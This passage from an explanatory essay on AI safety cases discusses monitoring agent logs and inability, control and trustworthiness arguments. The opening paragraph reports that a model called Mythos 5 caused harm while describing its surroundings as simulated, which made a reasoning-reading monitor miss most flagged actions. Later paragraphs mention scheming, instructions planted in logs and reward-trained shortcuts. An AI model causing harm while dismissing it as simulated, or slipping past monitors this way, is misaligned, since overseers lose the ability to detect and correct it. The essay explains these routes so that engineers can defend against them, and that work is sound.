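The method used to search logs can also hide failures. When one of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident, because Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In a different incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A company that counts failures in its logs should therefore check them both with and without the model's reasoning.

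### Safety cases based on inability

Industries such as nuclear power collect this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain until they retire the system.

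*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument is that the system can't cause a given harm. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't.

The original case for answer-only AI was largely an inability argument, because a system that only produces text can't delete a database. That premise is false when a program executes the text instead of displaying it. A developer could still offer evidence that the model lacks the skill to do harm, as inability arguments about cyberattacks usually do. This evidence helps rule out sophisticated attacks but not accidents, since deleting a database takes one short command.

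A company can still make an inability argument about the executor. If the executor's account can delete files in only one folder, no answer can make it delete the database, however capable or badly trained the model is. Engineers can check this by inspecting the permissions and trying forbidden commands. The argument has to cover every route to the harm, including other programs that act on the files in that folder.

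*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises an inability argument for leaving out this step. The argument was that a model without stealth or awareness of its situation couldn't cause harm by scheming, but it didn't prove that every route to such harm requires those abilities. The full safety case fixed this by examining the routes separately and adding controls.

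For the server, those routes include a mistaken command, an instruction planted in a log, a series of individually harmless deletions, and a shortcut that training has rewarded. Each route needs its own evidence. Restricted permissions may be enough to protect the database from all four, but not the files in the folder the program is allowed to clear. If engineers later give the executor another folder or connect it to a second program, they must check the routes again.
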